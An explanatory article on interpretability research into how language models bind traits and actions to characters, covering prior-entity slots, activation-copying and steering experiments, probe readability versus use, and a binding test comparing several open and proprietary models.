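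Separate directions remove the ambiguity that Johnston and colleagues described in the brain. If Alice is calm and Bob is brave, adding "calm" and "brave" together would not record which of them is calm and which is brave. When "calm" lies along a prior-entity direction, it can only belong to Alice, because the direction serves as an identifier.

The low correlation is better evidence that a classifier can separate the two traits than that the model stores them in perpendicular directions. To read Alice's trait during Bob's description, a classifier has to ignore Bob's trait, so training can make the two sets of weights dissimilar even if the stored vectors overlap somewhat.

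The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots depended on which character came last in the conversation, not on whether the user or the assistant was speaking.

### What the model does with each record

To test whether the model uses these records, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments with 200 prompts each. Each prompt lists six characters, four of whom are described in this order: "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

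In the first experiment, they asked who came after Alice. They also ran a second prompt with Alice and Carol swapped, which changes the right answer from Bob to David. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first. These sentences have the same words in both prompts, but the copied activations record Alice as the character before David. The edit raised David's score relative to Bob's. Copying only the attention keys had more effect than copying only the values, which makes sense if attention selects a token that records Alice as the preceding character.

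In the second experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighboring characters had opposite traits, using lists where none did. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they added the direction for "the preceding character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the preceding character is tall". This made the model more likely to answer "yes", and the reverse edit made it less likely to. They couldn't copy activations instead, because a copy might have included the model's conclusion that the two traits conflict.

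The edit worked at the input to the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token on its own, but not in the keys and values. The model thus seems to compare the two traits at Bob's token, where both are available. Bogdan and Lindsey had to scale the edit down to a tenth its original size because stronger versions seemed to destroy the record of Bob's own trait.

Direct questions gave a different result. In the third experiment, the researchers gave the model a list with no tall character and asked whether any character was tall. When they copied in the activations at Alice's sentence from a list in which she is tall, the model shifted toward "yes". Copying in the activations at Bob's sentence from the same list had almost no effect, although those activations should have recorded that the character before him was tall. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked the model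 to name the tall character, and it again did not use the prior-entity slot.

The naming experiment is weaker evidence than the yes-or-no experiment, because Alice's own tokens still encode her trait and the model may simply rely on those. This explanation is less convincing for the yes-or-no question, where one sign of a tall character should be enough. However, the multi-slot probe was trained on four-sentence descriptions, so its accuracy doesn't directly measure how readable Alice's trait is at Bob's tokens in these short lists.

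*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* may explain the neglect. It found that models retrieve and combine the information they need at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a record of the situation as they read. Such a model can retrieve information about Alice from her own tokens, so a copy on Bob's would be of little use.

### Information present and information used

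Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give a formal definition of this gap:

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

V is the correct attribute, H is the activation just before the answer and Y is the model's choice among the possible attributes. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes its choice from H, so it can't use more information about V than H contains. If there are eight equally likely attributes, an activation that fully identifies the correct one contains three bits of information about it, but a model that answers at random uses none of them.

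In one of their tasks, the text assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler after each, and asks for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, a linear probe still recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing among all possible values.

That comparison is generous, because only two values appear in the text. A probe could do well by detecting the word that the model didn't choose, even if it couldn't tell which key that word belonged to. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested their probes more strictly by keeping a list of eight pairs fixed and changing only which entity the question was about. A probe that only detected words in the list would be right one time in eight. Theirs were right about half the time on average and beat chance in 15 of 16 models. This test also includes questions that the models answered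 correctly, but it shows that the probes detect pairings and not only words.

Information can be easy for a probe to read and still have no effect on the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows why for questions with two possible answers. The model's choice depends only on the sign of

m = u·h

where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the output vectors for the two answers. Any change perpendicular to u leaves m the same, however large it is. In one test, a model answered "yes" to all 1,703 questions, although probes on its activations could distinguish valid cases from invalid ones.

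Greater distance therefore prevents confusion only in directions that the model reads to answer the question. The record in the prior-entity slot, for example, affects the answer to one question and not another. Moving Alice's trait even farther from Bob's wouldn't help with a direct question, because the model doesn't read Alice's trait to answer it.

Some failures to use information work differently. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes along the binding direction, and found that the response was no weaker on trials the model got wrong. Weak sensitivity to that direction therefore cannot explain the errors, and the researchers have not identified what does.

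The influence also differs between models. When Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed activations toward the known correct answer, they repaired all the errors in some models but only 18 percent in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Better probes alone would not let this edit repair the remaining errors, because it failed on them even when aimed at the correct answer.

Stating the pairing again is more effective. With 1,024 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When Karim and colleagues restated the correct pairing closer to the question, the model got 399 right. The model can therefore use a pairing stated nearby, but it may not have recovered the old record, since the new statement made that unnecessary.

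### Two people and one object

In the experiments on direct questions, the model could answer without using the prior-entity slot by looking up each character at that character's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey next tried to remove this option with texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The object comes last in each sentence, so no earlier activation can contain it. The model has to connect "food" with both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" at that word or after it. It then completes a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Answering "drinks" would be a binding error, and guessing between the two objects would be correct 50 percent of the time.

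Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on 400 such prompts. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

Most models were almost perfect when each pairing had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has only one object but lets the model record one pairing at each name.

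If a model just added everything together, we would expect it to perform at chance, because the activations at "food" and "drinks" would contain the same four items: Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes.

A model that records only one pairing at each object can reach 75 percent, for example by connecting food only with "Alice prepares" and drinks only with "Bob prepares".

| Sentence to complete | Correct answer | Expected accuracy |
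|---|---|---|
| Alice is the one who prepares | food | 100% |
| Bob is the one who prepares | drinks | 100% |
| Alice is the one who consumes | drinks | 50% |
| Bob is the one who consumes | food | 50% |

Only a score above 75 percent suggests that a model has done more than this. Even then, the model might have recorded one pairing per object and worked out the others by elimination. For example, if Alice prepares food, she must be the one who consumes drinks.

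The link between these errors and the prior-entity slot is plausible but unproven, because Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine activations in this test. The wording may also contribute, since "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is an unusual sentence and both control versions use more ordinary grammar. A simple limit of one pairing per token also does not explain why one of the four questions was consistently harder than the others.

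### How newer models succeed

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro might pass the test:

- They could combine each person and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", and store two of these at the object.
- They could put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another.
- They could avoid the problem by recording one pairing at "food" and the other at the period after it.

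Bogdan and Lindsey tested none of these explanations, and outside researchers can't inspect either model's activations. If the third explanation is correct, the models still record only one pairing per token.

The results cover models up to late 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, according to the release notes in *Claude Platform* (2026). The test can't be run in its original form on later Claude models because it supplies the start of the answer and examines only the next token. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not accept a pre-written start to its answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users also cannot turn off that model's reasoning.

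A newer model that reasons before answering could pass this test without ever recording two pairings on one token. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a reasoning model will often rewrite the difficult sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models already answered that version almost perfectly.
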